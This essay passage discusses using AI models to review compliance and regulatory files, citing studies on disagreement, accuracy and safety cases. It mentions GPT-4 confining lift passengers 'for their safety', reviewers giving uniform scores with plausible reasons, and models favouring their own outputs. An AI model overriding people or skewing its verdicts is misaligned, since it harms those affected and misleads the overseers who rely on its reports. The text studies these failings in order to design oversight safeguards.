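An AI reviewer can interpret a rule the same way every time and still miss what its writers meant. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 playing a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When told of a deadly virus and a lockdown, GPT-4 shut two passengers in the lift for their own safety.

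Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere measured such differences in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. Claude flagged 48% of the responses as problematic, while o3 flagged 36%. The researchers designed the scenarios to force a choice between two values, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher.

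In one case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm worked, and the response gave a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted the response because it was educational, while o3 counted it as a breach because it lacked a warning that it wasn't professional financial advice. In another, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the response listed plenty of accurate science but left those topics out. o3 found nothing false in it, while Claude marked the omission as a failure of factual accuracy.

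Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations, not carelessness. The text doesn't settle whether a teaching example needs a disclaimer, or whether leaving out a fact counts as inaccuracy. If OpenAI had used only one of the three models, that model would have filled these gaps with its own interpretation, much as a long-serving officer does. Its verdicts could have looked consistent, and nobody would have noticed the gaps.

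An oversight body could use AI models to test a draft criterion while leaving every decision to people. Before adopting the criterion, it could have several models apply the draft to old files, then clarify the wording wherever they disagree. A study by He and colleagues tried something similar on 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules made the models' judgments more consistent, and so did telling the models which method of interpretation to use. The rule's owner would still have to read some of the cases on which the models agree, in case they all share a reading that the drafters didn't intend.

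### How close AI reviewers come to human ones

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to AI oversight. Ten models read 120 invented excerpts from the technical files of high-risk AI systems and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each was to comply with an article of the EU AI Act. Three people with legal training also rated each excerpt. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human rating on all but seven excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, was more lenient than the median human rating on 54% of the excerpts and stricter on 2%.

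The human raters also differed, largely because one was much stricter than the rest and another much more lenient. A good AI reviewer might therefore be closer to the typical expert than some experts are. But a model wrote the excerpts, and each was about a single article, while a real file on a frontier model is longer and messier.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for replacing a human reviewer with an AI system. In the government process they studied, two people independently score each supplier's bid for a contract. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them, using the bid, the policy documents and the scoring rules. On 200 synthetic bids, the AI and human reviewers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The limit set in advance was 5%. Lee and colleagues concluded that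 the government could safely adopt the system, with continued monitoring.

This is reasonable evidence that the AI reviewer fits into a routine process without making it less consistent, but it doesn't show that either reviewer was right, because nobody knows the correct score for a bid. The 0.2-point advantage is also tiny, less than one bid in 200.

The result is even less informative about rare, novel cases. Suppose 2 of the 200 bids had raised a question that the scoring rules didn't cover. Mishandling both would have added at most one percentage point to the AI reviewer's inconsistency, leaving it well under the limit. Two bad scores may be tolerable in procurement, but an oversight body that judges ten frontier models a year might find that most of its important decisions raise questions its rules don't cover.

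Posner doubts that people want judges to follow rules strictly in such cases. He points out that law students also tend to apply rules rigidly, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges. An AI reviewer with the same habit would tend to handle unforeseen cases poorly, as fixed rules usually do.

### Mistakes that look like careful work

AI reviewers can write convincing reasons for worthless verdicts, so their reasons don't always help others find their mistakes. Mistral Small 3.2 gave nearly every proposal the same score but wrote a specific justification for each. Someone who read five of its reviews would probably have thought them careful. The fault became obvious only when Zhang and Yang compared the scores across hundreds of proposals. Human reviewers' reasons can mislead too, but a colleague would probably notice if one person submitted 300 reports with almost identical scores.

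Agreement can also hide mistakes. In Yorke's study of parliamentary questions, all eight set-ups agreed on the label for 908 questions, but the human coders had chosen a different label for 191 of them (21%). The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but a body that sent a person only the questions on which the set-ups disagreed would have missed all 191.

Users may also trust automated verdicts too readily. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 tools that offer to check whether an organisation complies with the Act, and warned that relying on current tools could create a false sense of compliance.

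### Reviewing a close relative

An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model it is reviewing. When Claude comments on Anthropic's assessment of Claude, the reviewer and the subject have learned from much of the same data and from the same company's idea of good behaviour. Correlated errors are therefore likely to be a bigger problem than they are between two human colleagues, who have learned from more separate experiences.

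The reviewer might also favour a model related to it. Ayyagari cites Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models can recognise their own outputs and prefer them. If training accidentally gave both models the same unwanted goal, the reviewer might not count behaviour that serves this goal as a fault.

Using a model from a different developer should help with favouritism, but it helps less with blind spots, since developers train on similar text and copy one another's methods. Yang and colleagues found that panels of models from different families were less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. A company may also refuse to send its secrets to a rival's model, in which case the oversight body could run a model with published weights on its own computers.

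Another reply is to leave hard cases to people. "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," Posner said of close calls. Someone must first identify the hard cases, and the model's own confidence is a poor guide. A body could send a case to a person if repeated runs disagree, if models from different developers disagree, or if the file contains something the criteria don't mention. It should also send a random sample of the cases that look easy. Human coders differed on 191 of the 908 unanimous questions, so a random tenth of the 908 would have included about 19 of them.

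People who decide hard cases need to stay in practice. If a model handles all the routine cases, new staff never learn on them, and the body may come to depend on a few experts who trained before the model was introduced. Staff should keep judging some routine cases themselves before seeing the model's verdict.

Regular audits are the third safeguard. The body can plant faults in files, as it would for human reviewers, and submit the same file under different developers' names to check for favouritism. It should do this after every known change of version or instructions, and also on fixed dates because a developer may alter a model without telling its users. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates such a change by secretly giving an AI judge stricter instructions. To detect an undisclosed change, the body can have the AI reviewer judge a fixed set of old files again, as it would after a change of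 human staff.
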